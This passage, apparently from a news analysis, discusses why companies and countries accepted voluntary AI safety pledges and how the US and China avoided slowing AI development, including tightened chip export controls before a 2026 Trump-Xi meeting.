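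The companies had their own reasons to accept the Accord. Voluntary standards can reassure customers and weaken the case for laws that would be harder to escape. Countries that signed the Paris Call mostly have much smaller AI industries than the United States or China, so they would lose less from limits on the most advanced systems. Promises made for these reasons can still be useful, just as an auditor hired for appearances can still find a real problem.

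But neither government agreed to slow development. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two months later, Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. American officials also kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to Huxiu. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged at the meeting, but that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.
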